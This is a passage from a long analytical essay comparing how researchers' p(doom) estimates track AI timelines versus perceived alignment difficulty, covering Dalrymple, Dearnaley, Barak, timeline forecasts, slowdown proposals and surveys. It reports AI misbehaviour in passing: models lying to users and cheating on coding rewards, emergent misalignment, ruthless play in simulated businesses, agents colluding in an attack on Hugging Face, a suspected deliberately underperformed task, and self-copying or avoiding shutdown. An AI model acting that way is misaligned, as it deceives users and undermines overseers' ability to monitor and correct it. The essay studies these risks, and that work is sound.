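Dalrymple was eight when he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and for years he assumed that very intelligent machines would also be very wise. AlphaGo Zero changed his mind. The program taught itself the board game Go without studying any human games, then beat the version that had learned from human players. He reasoned that if AI could get that good without learning from people, it could also become dangerous without picking up any of their values.

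Language models, by contrast, learn from an enormous amount of human writing before developers train them to pursue goals. In the dialogue with Alfour, Dalrymple claimed that between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, models had "grokked the natural abstraction of what it means to be Good". A natural abstraction is a concept that many different minds would arrive at because it captures a real pattern, as Chinese and Babylonian mathematicians both found the quadratic equation. To grok it is to understand the concept rather than just copy examples of it. Dalrymple thought that the most efficient way for an AI to become capable was to learn nearly every human concept, including goodness, and correct the inconsistencies. In his view, this made alignment "much much easier than I had thought".

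He did not mean that models always behave well. In a second dialogue, with tutor vals (the pseudonym of a board member of the French Centre for AI Safety), Dalrymple refined the old distinction between knowing values and caring about them. He distinguished between models that understand those values, models that act on them by default, and models that act on them even when somebody is trying to make them do otherwise. He thought current models were only "in the right basin", meaning close enough to goodness that they would move closer as they reflected on themselves and improved.

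Part of his evidence came from experiments on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training in bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Researchers fine-tuned a model on insecure code, and it began praising Hitler when asked about its favourite politician. Dalrymple concluded that models represent good and evil as opposite ends of a single scale, so that training on almost anything moves a model's whole character one way or the other. He argued that a model starts out slightly good because human writing is good on balance, that methods like Constitutional AI make it better, and that rewarding it for passing tests by any means makes it worse. He thought OpenAI had overdone this kind of reward training with o3, which he called "a pathological liar".

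The experiments directly show only that the effects of bad training spread, and Dalrymple inferred that the effects of good training do too. Kutasov's results are better evidence for that inference, since training Claude models to give ethical advice improved their own conduct. The experiments on bad training also give a reason for concern, because if a narrow set of bad examples can corrupt a model, a careless developer could do so by accident. Dalrymple expected companies to correct such mistakes because misaligned products don't sell. On his theory, they would notice the problem because a model that goes bad in one respect goes bad in others.

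If Dalrymple is right, Hubinger has less reason to fear a failure that nobody notices. But one of Labenz's examples counts against the theory. When the company Andon Labs had models run simulated businesses, Claude played ruthlessly, while OpenAI's GPT played fairly. Dalrymple suspected that Anthropic had taught Claude to treat tests as games, by telling it during training that it was in a test and that breaking the rules would help to expose flaws, though he admitted he couldn't prove it. If the explanation is correct, a model can behave badly in one kind of situation and well in the rest, so bad behaviour does not always spread to where users would see it. He also accepted that his theory would not apply to a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly outrun its alignment.

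None of this evidence comes from a superintelligence, so to extend his conclusion that far, Dalrymple relies on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks of them. He expects a sufficiently intelligent system to discover these truths, and he thinks cooperation is the best long-run strategy. According to Dalrymple, Yudkowsky thinks an AI can have almost any goal and expects AIs that single-mindedly maximise some outcome to defeat gentler ones. Dalrymple called moral realism the heart of their disagreement. A reader of the second dialogue described Dalrymple's theory as "currently only a promissory note".

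### Evidence he could not pass on

Since GPT-2, Dalrymple had questioned new language models to see whether they were becoming wise. He said they were not until Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 in 2025. He thought Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were steps in the wrong direction and that Fable 5 was back on track. He told Alfour that people with more than 1,000 hours of experience could get a good sense of a new model in about two hours, and that existing benchmarks did not measure wisdom well.

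He told The Cognitive Revolution that this evidence was so empirical, as opposed to rigorous, "that I can't even transfer the evidence". Listeners had not had the experience that convinced him, and he said it would be wrong for them to update their own estimates just because he was convinced. Everyone else has only the published experiments, which are much weaker support for a figure as low as 5%.

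His breakdown of the remaining danger shows how confident he was. He divided it into five parts of about 1% each:

- AI does not tend towards wisdom after all.
- Solar farms crowd out the land that people need for food.
- Somebody uses AI to make a biological weapon.
- A country attacks with a military AI, wrongly believing that it has the advantage.
- Two powerful but violent coalitions go to war.

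Only the first is simply the chance that he is wrong about alignment. Suppose that if he is wrong, the chance of extinction returns to 45%, the middle of his old range. Then:

chance that he is wrong = 1% ÷ 45% = about 2%

If he allowed a 10% chance of being wrong, that part of his estimate would be 4.5%, and his total would be above 8%. Two percent is a very low chance of error for a judgement that he formed largely in conversation and had reversed twice before. Andrew Critch, a researcher with similar views on ethics, also had an estimate between 70% and 80% in 2022. Dalrymple said that their conversations had helped to lower Critch's estimate, but only to somewhere below 50%.

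### Alfour's objections

Gabriel Alfour, whose projects help people coordinate on slowing AI down, wanted to know where Dalrymple's impressions came from. He argued that people adapt to whatever they spend time with, so even a very clever person who talks to language models all day learns to find their answers convincing, much as someone who inspects thousands of portraits develops a taste in portraits. Alfour would have trusted the impressions more if they had come from testing models in many real moral situations and recording whether they acted well.

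Dalrymple largely agreed about the danger. In late 2024 he had discouraged people from having such conversations, and he still wanted some to refuse, in case models were misleading everyone who talked to them. He said he would have stayed away himself if his only concern had been his own epistemic integrity. But he thought he was unusually well suited to understanding what goes on inside these systems, and that humanity would benefit from the exchange. These reasons for taking the risk don't show that his judgement was unaffected.

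Alfour also denied that there was any single concept of goodness for a model to discover. He said that if morality were like calculating integrals, people would by now have an agreed definition and standard solutions to whole classes of moral problems. Dalrymple replied that people could find the area of a circle centuries before anyone defined an integral, and cited the rule of law and the rights to life and property as early moral solutions. Alfour answered that those rights were full of qualifications, and that this showed people did not really understand them. Dalrymple predicted that confusion about the classic moral dilemmas would largely dissolve by 2032. Others can check that prediction, but it may come true too late to help anyone decide what to do about AI.

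The two were closer on the models' honesty. Alfour said that models regularly lied to him, in conversation and when writing code, and Dalrymple agreed that they often tried to deceive their users. Dalrymple compared a model to a student who understands calculus but still gets exam questions wrong, and who will improve with practice. The comparison fits honest mistakes better than lies, because a model could lie while knowing what honesty requires. Dalrymple blamed the lies partly on reinforcement learning for coding tasks, which had rewarded cheating. Alfour said that nobody should use such models in critical systems, and Dalrymple agreed, except where developers required the models to use formal verification tools.

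Alfour also doubted that a model's moral sense showed what it would do with power, since most people would be terrible rulers too. Dalrymple replied that no single AI was likely to have that much power, because millions of copies run at once and none has much advantage over the others. He later gave Labenz an example with 20 AIs working together, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance per day of turning against its users. A majority would practically never turn on the same day if their failures were independent. If all 20 shared a flaw, as copies of an automated researcher might, the chance would stay at 1 in 1,000 per day, or about 31% over a year. Dalrymple thought that giving them different instructions would probably make them varied enough, and that using models from different companies would help further.

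### What the extinction estimate leaves out

Dalrymple still thought more time would help. He told Labenz that a better-coordinated humanity would pause for about 12 years to improve its alignment methods, and that this would bring the risk down to about 2%. By his own figures, the lack of those years accounts for up to 3 percentage points, more than half of the remaining risk. In the second dialogue he had called a risk of 5 to 8% unacceptable.

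He nevertheless wanted AI development to go faster. He would have preferred a pause in 2023 but thought the chance of agreeing one had gone. He also thought freely available models were already close to dangerous abilities in hacking and biology. In his view, if the leading companies stopped now, the world would face those models without the well-aligned superintelligence it needed to defend itself. His shorter timeline and his lower estimate of how hard alignment is both support going faster, but the argument depends heavily on the second, because acceleration would bring the danger forward if he is wrong about alignment.

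The warning in The Guardian also concerned reliability, the economy and security, where an extinction estimate doesn't measure the harm. An AI system that makes a mistake in a power station, or helps criminals shut down a hospital's computers, can do great damage without threatening human survival. Dalrymple expected cyberattacks to do much more damage over the next couple of years, but he didn't think they would be an existential catastrophe. He also gave a 20 to 30% chance to a "somewhat dystopian" concentration of power, which he counted separately from his p(doom) because he didn't consider it catastrophic. Adding the two gives a chance of up to 35% that things go very badly, even with alignment nearly solved.

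Dalrymple also told Labenz it was "100% inevitable" that biological humans would gradually lose their power over the next century, even collectively, but he did not count this in his p(doom). He expected them to hand over power voluntarily because AI would make better decisions, and he did not think this was necessarily bad. Carlsmith, who was considering cases where AI takes power against people's wishes, gave a 95% chance that losing it permanently would be an existential catastrophe. Someone who accepted all of Dalrymple's forecasts but thought a voluntary loss was just as bad could report a p(doom) of nearly 100%.

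## Two 2026 attempts to compare the work left with the time left

Dalrymple relied partly on impressions of language models that he could not pass on to others. Roger Dearnaley, an alignment researcher who used to work at Google, tried to estimate the difficulty of alignment in person-years (one person's full-time work for a year), a unit that other people can check. In a forum essay from early 2026, *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (Dearnaley, 2026), he compared the work left with the time left and concluded that the field was not on track.

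### Steam engines, rockets and a problem in mathematics

Dearnaley started from the graph by Chris Olah that Hubinger had also used. Its scale runs from "trivial" through "steam engine", "Apollo" and "P versus NP" to "impossible". P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Dearnaley asked Claude Opus to estimate roughly how much work each of the three middle labels represents. He then asked Claude and ChatGPT how much work people had already done on AI safety.

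| Project | What the estimate counts | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety, 1700–1900 | Safety work only | 15,000–30,000 |
| Apollo and the rocketry that led to it, 1903–1972 | All the engineering | 3.3–3.7 million |
| P versus NP, since 1971 | All the mathematics | 3,000–6,000 so far, perhaps 6,000–60,000 in total |
| AI safety and alignment, since 2001 | All the research | 3,600–27,000 so far |

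He then asked how far the older projects had got after the same amount of work. Steam-engine safety reached 3,600 person-years in about 1870, when engineers had safety valves and much of thermodynamics but still had 75–88% of the work to do. They had nearly or completely finished by 27,000 person-years, around 1900. Rocketry reached 3,600 person-years in about 1945, when German V-2s were hitting London. It reached 27,000 in about 1954, when an American successor to the V-2 could fly 200 miles before crashing and most informed observers would have said a Moon landing was decades or generations away.

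Dearnaley thought alignment was less advanced than steam-engine safety had been after the same effort, and more advanced than rocketry. He therefore placed its difficulty between the two. This depends on how much of alignment is already done, and here he had only what he called a gut feeling. He guessed about 10%, or perhaps 20% leaving out detailed labour that AI might take over. The total then follows:

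total work = work done so far ÷ share of the job finished

The lowest result is 3,600 ÷ 20%, or 18,000 person-years, and the highest is 27,000 ÷ 10%, or 270,000. If people had finished only 1% of the job, the highest total would be 2.7 million, which is close to Apollo's total. His main argument against a problem that large was that investors were betting heavily that companies could build and control AGI, whereas nobody made a comparable bet on rockets in 1954. But investors can expect large profits from AI without knowing anything about how to align a superintelligence.

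### The weakest steps

The estimates of past work are shaky. Claude and ChatGPT often gave different figures for how much safety research people had done, mostly because they adjusted the same published headcount by different amounts. One of ChatGPT's ranges, 12,000–26,000 person-years, did not overlap with Claude's 5,300–8,700. Dearnaley wondered whether one of the models was deliberately doing the task badly. To account for the disagreement, he took the lowest and highest figures from all the estimates.

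He had no second opinion on steam engines. The largest item in that estimate is 10,000–20,000 person-years of boiler inspection, but the accompanying note multiplies 500–1,500 inspectors by 45 years, which gives 22,500–67,500. The smaller range could be right if there were far fewer inspectors for most of the period. Otherwise the steam total could be as high as 77,000 person-years, and alignment could more easily be a problem of that size.

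Dearnaley also measured the projects differently, counting only safety work for steam engines but all the engineering for Apollo. This was partly because safety work is hard to separate from other engineering in rocketry and partly because it spread out the scale. Alignment could therefore take less work than Apollo as a whole but far more than the work of keeping its astronauts alive.

A more basic difficulty is that person-years measure effort, and some problems can't be solved by effort alone. P versus NP had taken no more person-years than steam-engine safety, but few people are able to work on it and it may need an idea that nobody has had. If alignment is like that, much of the work so far may contribute little, and the share already done could be close to zero. Dearnaley doubted this because most safety work adds precautions and patches holes, as in aviation or nuclear power. He saw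 cryptography as an exception. However, cryptographers have to defend against intelligent opponents who look for the one remaining hole, as a misaligned superintelligence would.

Adding people may not speed up even ordinary research if each experiment has to wait for the previous one. Suppose the remaining work consists of 8,000 person-years that people can divide among themselves and, alongside it, a chain of experiments that takes six years however many people work on it. A thousand researchers would need eight years, while either two thousand or four thousand would need six.

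AI could change which problems benefit from more effort. Dearnaley thought it would be hard to expand work on P versus NP much without help from AGI, which suggests that AGI could make this easier. But a computer can check a mathematical proof, and nobody has a comparable way to check that a superintelligence is aligned.

The total amount of work also doesn't show whether people can recover from mistakes along the way. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* cites Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes in 1769 and allegedly drove it into a wall. Later engineers could learn from the crash. The post argues that a similar oversight with superintelligence could kill everyone, and that a company could also rush ahead before doing even fairly easy work. A commenter replied that Olah's scale is best read as the total effort needed, however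 people spend it. On that reading, the estimate of effort should already include the need to get it right the first time, since a field that can't learn from disasters has to test more beforehand.

### Why his p(doom) fell

Dearnaley's p(doom) had once been at least twice as high as it was in 2026, though he gave no figures. He attributed most of the fall to language models and to progress in aligning them. Like Leike, he found it reassuring that these models learn human concepts from text. He added that a language model has no fixed goal and can play many characters. It might therefore behave dangerously in 1% of conversations and well in the rest, and he thought society was more likely to survive that than an AI that was always hostile. The same flexibility makes models easy to jailbreak.

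He also thought it was lucky that models reason in text. A language model can do only a limited amount of processing before it has to write something down, so on a hard problem it leaves a record that people or other models can read. In one study he cited, monitoring a model's written reasoning caught 95% of its cheating, compared with 60% when monitoring its actions.

Dearnaley kept these reasons apart from his timeline, which he said had moved in both directions without a consistent trend. His lower p(doom) therefore mainly reflects a change in how difficult he thought alignment was. But he suspected the main cause might be an earlier mistake of letting deliberate planning for the worst turn into expecting the worst. If so, he may have learned less about alignment from language models than the size of the fall suggests. Carlsmith had corrected his estimate in the opposite direction.

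### Growth and the deadline

Dearnaley used a growth rate of about 20% a year for the field, taken from Stephen McAleese, to see whether the work would finish in time. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that the equivalent of 400 people worked full time on AI safety in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, 600 of them in technical research. On those estimates, the field grew about 40% a year, and technical research alone grew 26%, so 20% may be too low.

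If a field has always grown by 20% a year, the total work it has done also grows by 20% a year. In five years that total grows to about 2.5 times its size, from 10% of the job to 25%, or from 20% to 50%. Dearnaley wanted the field to grow by 50% a year instead. The workforce would then be 7.6 times as large after five years, but the total work done would rise only fourfold, to 40% or 80%, because most of the new people would have joined recently.

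Extending his calculation gives the time needed to finish:

| Annual growth | If 10% is done | If 20% is done |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.6 years | 8.8 years |
| 50% | 7.5 years | 5.7 years |

Dearnaley assumed people had 5 to 20 years. If every arrival date in that range is equally likely, the chance that the work takes longer than the time available is about 51% in the slowest case and under 5% in the fastest. Because of the stakes, he wanted the work finished within five years, the early end of the range, and even the fastest case slightly misses that target. He hoped AI would help, but he didn't want near-AGI systems to finish the work unsupervised, which he compared to asking a possible fox to design a henhouse.

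### Barak's four graphs

In March 2026, OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak summarised his view in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Barak, 2026). The graphs are drawings of his intuitions. He cited data for some of his claims, such as METR's measurements and AI companies' revenue for the rise in capabilities. He did not estimate how much of the work was done, and readers cannot use the graphs to measure how fast alignment is improving or to work out when it will be good enough.

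Barak thought that alignment was improving as models became more capable, which fits the audits that reassured Leike, but too slowly to match the higher stakes. If a model's failure rate halves in a year while the harm from each failure grows fourfold, the expected harm per task doubles, so someone can think alignment is improving and still become more worried. Barak wanted to speed up the improvement. He expected this to take many rounds of experiments, with AI helping but not supplying a "magic bullet". He didn't think people could wait for AI to solve the problem, because companies would keep using AI for riskier work in the meantime.

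His best news was that alignment had kept improving even though models were arguably already past the point where people could supervise them reliably. Developers could use models to monitor other models because they saw little scheming or collusion. Four months later, hundreds of OpenAI's own agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. That makes it much less safe to rely on models not colluding, though it doesn't prove that a model assigned to watch others would help them cheat.

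Barak considered society's lack of preparation the worst news. He acknowledged this was perhaps the best argument for a pause, but thought a pause was infeasible and doubted governments would use the time well. His pessimism on this point would remain even if alignment turned out to be easy.

### How much time is left

Since Barak and Dearnaley wrote, some forecasters have come to expect much less time. In April, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

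The change in November was much larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The term means roughly an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Even Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

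Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. They calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in their most aggressive forecast from August, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. Their simpler extrapolations mostly put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

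METR's figures are evidence about speed, not evidence that alignment needs more work, but they still matter for Dearnaley's calculation. At 20% annual growth, the field would go from having done 10% of the job to about 14% in two years, or from 20% to about 29%.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that METR had measured the automation of AI research, while the disagreement is largely about what happens afterwards. An AI could excel at AI research and still lack the data it needs to master other fields. His objection is stronger against the forecast for AI that beats experts at everything than against the one for an automated AI researcher. Others also changed their forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030 and that Paul Christiano thought AI might take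 over within 6 to 12 months.

### What a delay buys

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, reported that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, and Amodei proposed a legal minimum wait of 60 to 90 days.

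Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thought the model slightly underestimated the effect. Anthropic was delaying one training run while its other research continued.

| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
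|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are also medians, and they assume that the waiting periods continue as AI speeds up its own development. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, got similar results for superintelligence. They found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is not independent confirmation. They explained that the delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

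With the 1,100 people McAleese counted, three extra days would provide about nine person-years of safety work, and 126 days would provide about 380. Even by Dearnaley's most favourable figures, more than 14,000 person-years of work remain. The delay may still be useful if Anthropic uses it to make the next model safer, a benefit that the figure of 2 to 3 days does not measure. But Lifland thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement.

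### Why dates and difficulty are linked

Dearnaley estimated the work and the time separately, but the amount of work depends partly on when very capable AI arrives. If it arrives soon, it will probably resemble today's language models, because developers will have had little time to replace them. Dearnaley considered such models comparatively easy to align. He assumed that the first superintelligence would resemble a language model or at least use one, and warned that a different design could bring back some of the old problems.

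*An Explication of Alignment Optimism* gives a related reason for hope. The first AI to transform the economy may be "really dumb" in many ways, so people could use it for alignment research before it became dangerous. The author still thought a p(doom) of 50% was reasonable, and acknowledged this hope weakens as reinforcement learning becomes more important. A commenter objected that most of the risk comes from the superintelligences that would follow a few years later.

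Longer timelines can therefore make someone more pessimistic. One commenter in another forum debate said this had happened to him over the past year. He had come to expect that language models would be replaced by designs that reason in internal numbers people can't read. Many safety plans depend on reading a model's reasoning, so he thought people could learn little about these successors from evidence on today's models. Another participant replied that some of these designs might be easier to interpret. The commenter agreed, but his main concern was losing the written reasoning.

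Suppose alignment fails 20% of the time for AI that resembles a language model and 50% of the time for other designs. If AI arrives early, there is a 90% chance that it resembles a language model, so the risk is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 50%, or 23%. If it arrives late, that chance is 40% and the risk is 38%. Extra years of research would reduce both failure rates. If research halved them, the late risk would be 19% and waiting would be safer. If it cut them by only a quarter, the late risk would be 28.5%, still above the early risk of 23%.

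In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a superintelligence that arrives early may be less likely to have a familiar design. If AI automates research in 2027, it could try many new designs within months, so the first superintelligence might arrive soon but have little in common with the models that made Dearnaley more hopeful.

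## What people said when asked directly: forum answers and surveys

In April 2023, someone asked about p(doom) on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk. The questioner had heard many people raise their estimates because timelines had shortened, and wondered why they hadn't also reconsidered how hard alignment would be, given how different language models were from the AI they used to fear. The questioner argued that language models tend to repeat human wisdom, and that an agent built from one, like AutoGPT, can't even think in private.

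Six people posted answers:

| Change reported | Answers | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| Dates only | 1 | Timelines shortened, but because of GPT-2 |
| Difficulty only | 1 | p(doom) rose because AI had turned out to have no morality of its own, and to be cheap |
| Both | 1 | Timelines shortened and p(doom) fell |
| Neither | 3 | Language models were no surprise; they might speed up AGI; more people might now see the problem |

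The person who reported both changes lowered their p(doom) because they thought machines would now probably work out what people mean by "good" before becoming capable enough to seriously deceive anyone or escape from a lab. The shorter timeline made them feel urgency, and they were considering retraining. The imaginary researcher in the first section reported the same combination, and this person gave a separate reason for each change.

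Daniel Kokotajlo, later of the AI Futures Project, rejected the premise because he thought events were well within the range of what people had predicted. He accepted Leike's point that language models are a safer starting point than agents trained from scratch in games, but he still expected things to go badly. He reported no change in either judgement, so his answer counts as "neither".

Another respondent hadn't updated much in the past year because GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had already persuaded them that language models could do many kinds of thinking, particularly after a blog post about the model playing chess. GPT-4 mostly confirmed this view. A comparison of their views just before and just after ChatGPT would show almost no change, although language models had shortened their timeline considerably.

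The one answer about difficulty is the hardest to classify. Its writer had doubted the orthogonality thesis, the idea that an AI can combine high intelligence with almost any goal, until they saw ChaosGPT, an agent set up to pursue destructive goals. But ChaosGPT was following its user's instructions, so it is good evidence that people can give a language model a bad goal and much weaker evidence that developers will struggle to give one a good goal. The writer also called capable autonomous agents "just a matter of time", so another reader might count the answer under both headings.

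None of the six people who answered said that shorter timelines since ChatGPT had raised their p(doom). Some comments underneath came closer to what the questioner had complained of. One person had expected AGI around 2045, when cheap computing would match the processing power of the brain, and now saw a significant chance of it within the decade, partly because language models could more or less write code. Another clearly conflated timelines with difficulty, writing that their p(doom) had been high already and had risen modestly, without saying which of the two had raised it. Six voluntary answers can't show how common each pattern was, and because the questioner had accused people of a mistake, those who thought they hadn't made it were probably more likely to reply.

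The longest argument in the thread was about how quickly AI would go from human level to far beyond it. One participant thought progress past human level would be slow because the brain was already close to the limits of efficiency. Kokotajlo replied that even if most of those limits were real, superintelligence would still follow human-level AI within weeks. The speed matters for Leike's plan, which needs enough time between AI that can help with alignment research and AI that is too capable to supervise.

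### Two updates on the Effective Altruism Forum

A thread on the Effective Altruism Forum about how people's views had changed in 2023 drew two detailed replies. Both writers said they had lowered their p(doom), mainly because governments and the public had started to take AI seriously. In Carlsmith's chain of premises, this reason falls under the strength of humanity's response.

The first writer lowered their estimate from about 30% to about 25% and reported no change in timelines. Language models did not seem to act as agents by default, so this writer worried less about misalignment over the next five years and more about misuse. The second writer's p(doom) also fell, but the drop was limited because they had come to think long timelines less likely. They had also become much more optimistic about using human feedback to make AI behave reasonably in normal situations.

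The second writer later took back part of that optimism after reading a remark by Sherjil Ozair, a former DeepMind employee who had worked on training Google's Gemini models with human feedback. In this method, developers train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the main model to produce answers that score well. Ozair said that larger models find more ways to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so developers have to keep collecting new preferences and retraining it. The writer concluded that the labour behind a well-behaved chatbot, which outsiders don't see, is a better guide to how hard alignment is than the chatbot's behaviour.

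### AI authors before and after ChatGPT

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers a few months before ChatGPT and again about a year later, using nearly identical questions about dates and alignment. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* received 738 responses between June and August 2022, and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* received 2,778 in October 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) analysed the 2023 responses in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. All respondents to both surveys had recently published at leading AI venues.

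The main question on dates was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On the difficulty of alignment, respondents read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that a powerful AI will give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want, then said how hard this problem was compared with other problems in AI. An earlier survey, in 2016, included both questions, and *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI, AI Expert Surveys* gives one of its figures on difficulty.

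| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Alignment is "much harder" than other AI problems | 9% | 26% | 21% |
| Alignment is "harder" | | 31% | 36% |
| Total for the two answers | | 57% | 57% |

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date moved 13 years closer, while the share who considered alignment harder than other problems stayed the same. Some answers shifted from "much harder" to "harder", but others shifted the opposite way. Scored from 1 ("much easier") to 5 ("much harder"), the answers averaged 3.64 in 2022 and 3.62 in 2023. The median answer on extinction also stayed the same.

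Between 2016 and 2022, by contrast, the expected date moved by only one year, while the share who called alignment much harder nearly tripled. So the two judgements did not move together in either period, and the large rise in perceived difficulty came before ChatGPT. AI authors as a group resemble Hinton and Bengio, who mainly changed their expected dates in 2023.

The surveys are better evidence for the change in dates. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents when the chance would reach 50%, and the other half what the chance would be by particular years. In 2023 the first wording produced an estimate of 17 years and the second 34, so the wording made a bigger difference than ChatGPT did. But even the longer estimate was shorter than the combined estimate of 37 years from 2022. A separate question about when machines could take over every occupation, which sounds like much the same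 event, also produced an earlier date, 2116 instead of 2164. None of these estimates is very reliable as a forecast, but they all moved earlier.

The flat answers on difficulty could hide a real change in views, because respondents were comparing alignment with other problems in AI. Suppose someone in 2022 thought alignment needed 40 years of work and a typical AI problem needed 20. If they decided after seeing GPT-4 that both would take half as long, alignment would still take twice as long as the typical problem, and their answer would stay the same. Such a change would be most likely in a year of rapid AI progress.

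Russell's argument also covers only part of the subject. The summary stresses how hard it is to write down what people value, and the tendency of capable systems to gather resources and protect themselves. Much of it concerns specifying values, the part of the problem that Barnett, in the dispute over GPT-4, thought had become easier. The AI authors' answers give no sign that they agreed with him. The question deals less with whether an AI would care about the values it was given.

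Only 17% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2022 responded, and only 15% in 2023. For the 2023 survey, the group recruited from six publication venues instead of two, changed the order of some questions and offered participants $50. Grace and colleagues found that the extra venues had no notable effect on opinions. People with strong views may still have been more likely to take part. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field, and that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI. A bias that was the same in both years would distort each year's answers more than the change between them.

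A bigger obstacle is that different people answered each time, so the totals can't show how often one person changed their mind about both dates and difficulty. In the totals, opinion moved on dates but not on the difficulty of alignment. The result on difficulty would look the same if nobody had changed their mind, or if a fifth of researchers had come to find alignment harder and another fifth easier.

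### Forecasters who agreed on powerful AI and disagreed about the danger

For the study *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, run in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. Eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The other eleven were experts worried about AI. For eight weeks they read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls, and each group learned to summarise the other's arguments well. They also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about the risk by 2100.

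| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Powerful AI meant AI that outperforms people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The groups gave almost the same chance of it arriving by 2100, so that number can't explain why their risk estimates differed by a factor of more than 150. Dividing each group's final risk by its chance of arrival puts the risk if powerful AI arrives at roughly 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. Dividing one median by another is not exact, but no correction would close a gap that large. If the sceptics had used the other group's 88% chance of arrival, their final estimate would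 still have rounded to 0.12%.

Dates may still have mattered. The groups' forecasts of when AI would displace humans were 405 years apart, and the institute names the time until AI far exceeds people in all relevant fields as one of the main sources of disagreement. The others were how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everybody, and how well society would respond. Dates therefore explain either none of the gap or possibly a great deal of it, depending on which level of AI one means. The institute's summary doesn't estimate how much they explain, and any estimate would depend on the order of the calculation, as it did for the imaginary researcher.

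The cruxes are the best evidence of what might change their minds. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of 20. The concerned group's most important questions tended to be about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics were more interested in lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power. News about alignment could therefore change the concerned group's estimates without changing the sceptics'.

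In the study, the two groups' estimates were closer over the longer period partly because the question was broader. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years and the concerned group gave 40%, but these outcomes included large falls in population and widespread misery as well as extinction.

### Surveys of people who work on AI safety

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports on a spring 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers that covered both timelines and the difficulty of alignment. Most did not expect AGI within five years, and most did not think alignment research was on track to solve alignment. They were also fairly unenthusiastic about plans to have AI solve alignment, which is roughly what Leike hopes for.

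But as with Aschenbrenner's claim, being "on track" depends on the time left as well as the work left, so the answer alone doesn't show how hard the researchers thought alignment was. The two answers together do rule out that this pessimism came mainly from a belief that AGI was less than five years away.

When asked to predict one another's answers, the researchers thought that the alignment community generally expected AGI within five years, but most of its members who took the survey did not. This may help explain the complaint on LessWrong, because a person who hears colleagues sound alarmed can easily assume that they have very short timelines, even when they are alarmed for another reason. Berg and colleagues recruited nearly all their participants by posting on the same forum, so the two samples probably have similar biases.

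A later survey, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, collected both AGI dates and risk estimates from 59 people who attended a 2026 summit on existential risk. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. People with shorter timelines tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, which means that about 6% of the variation in one answer is associated with the other.

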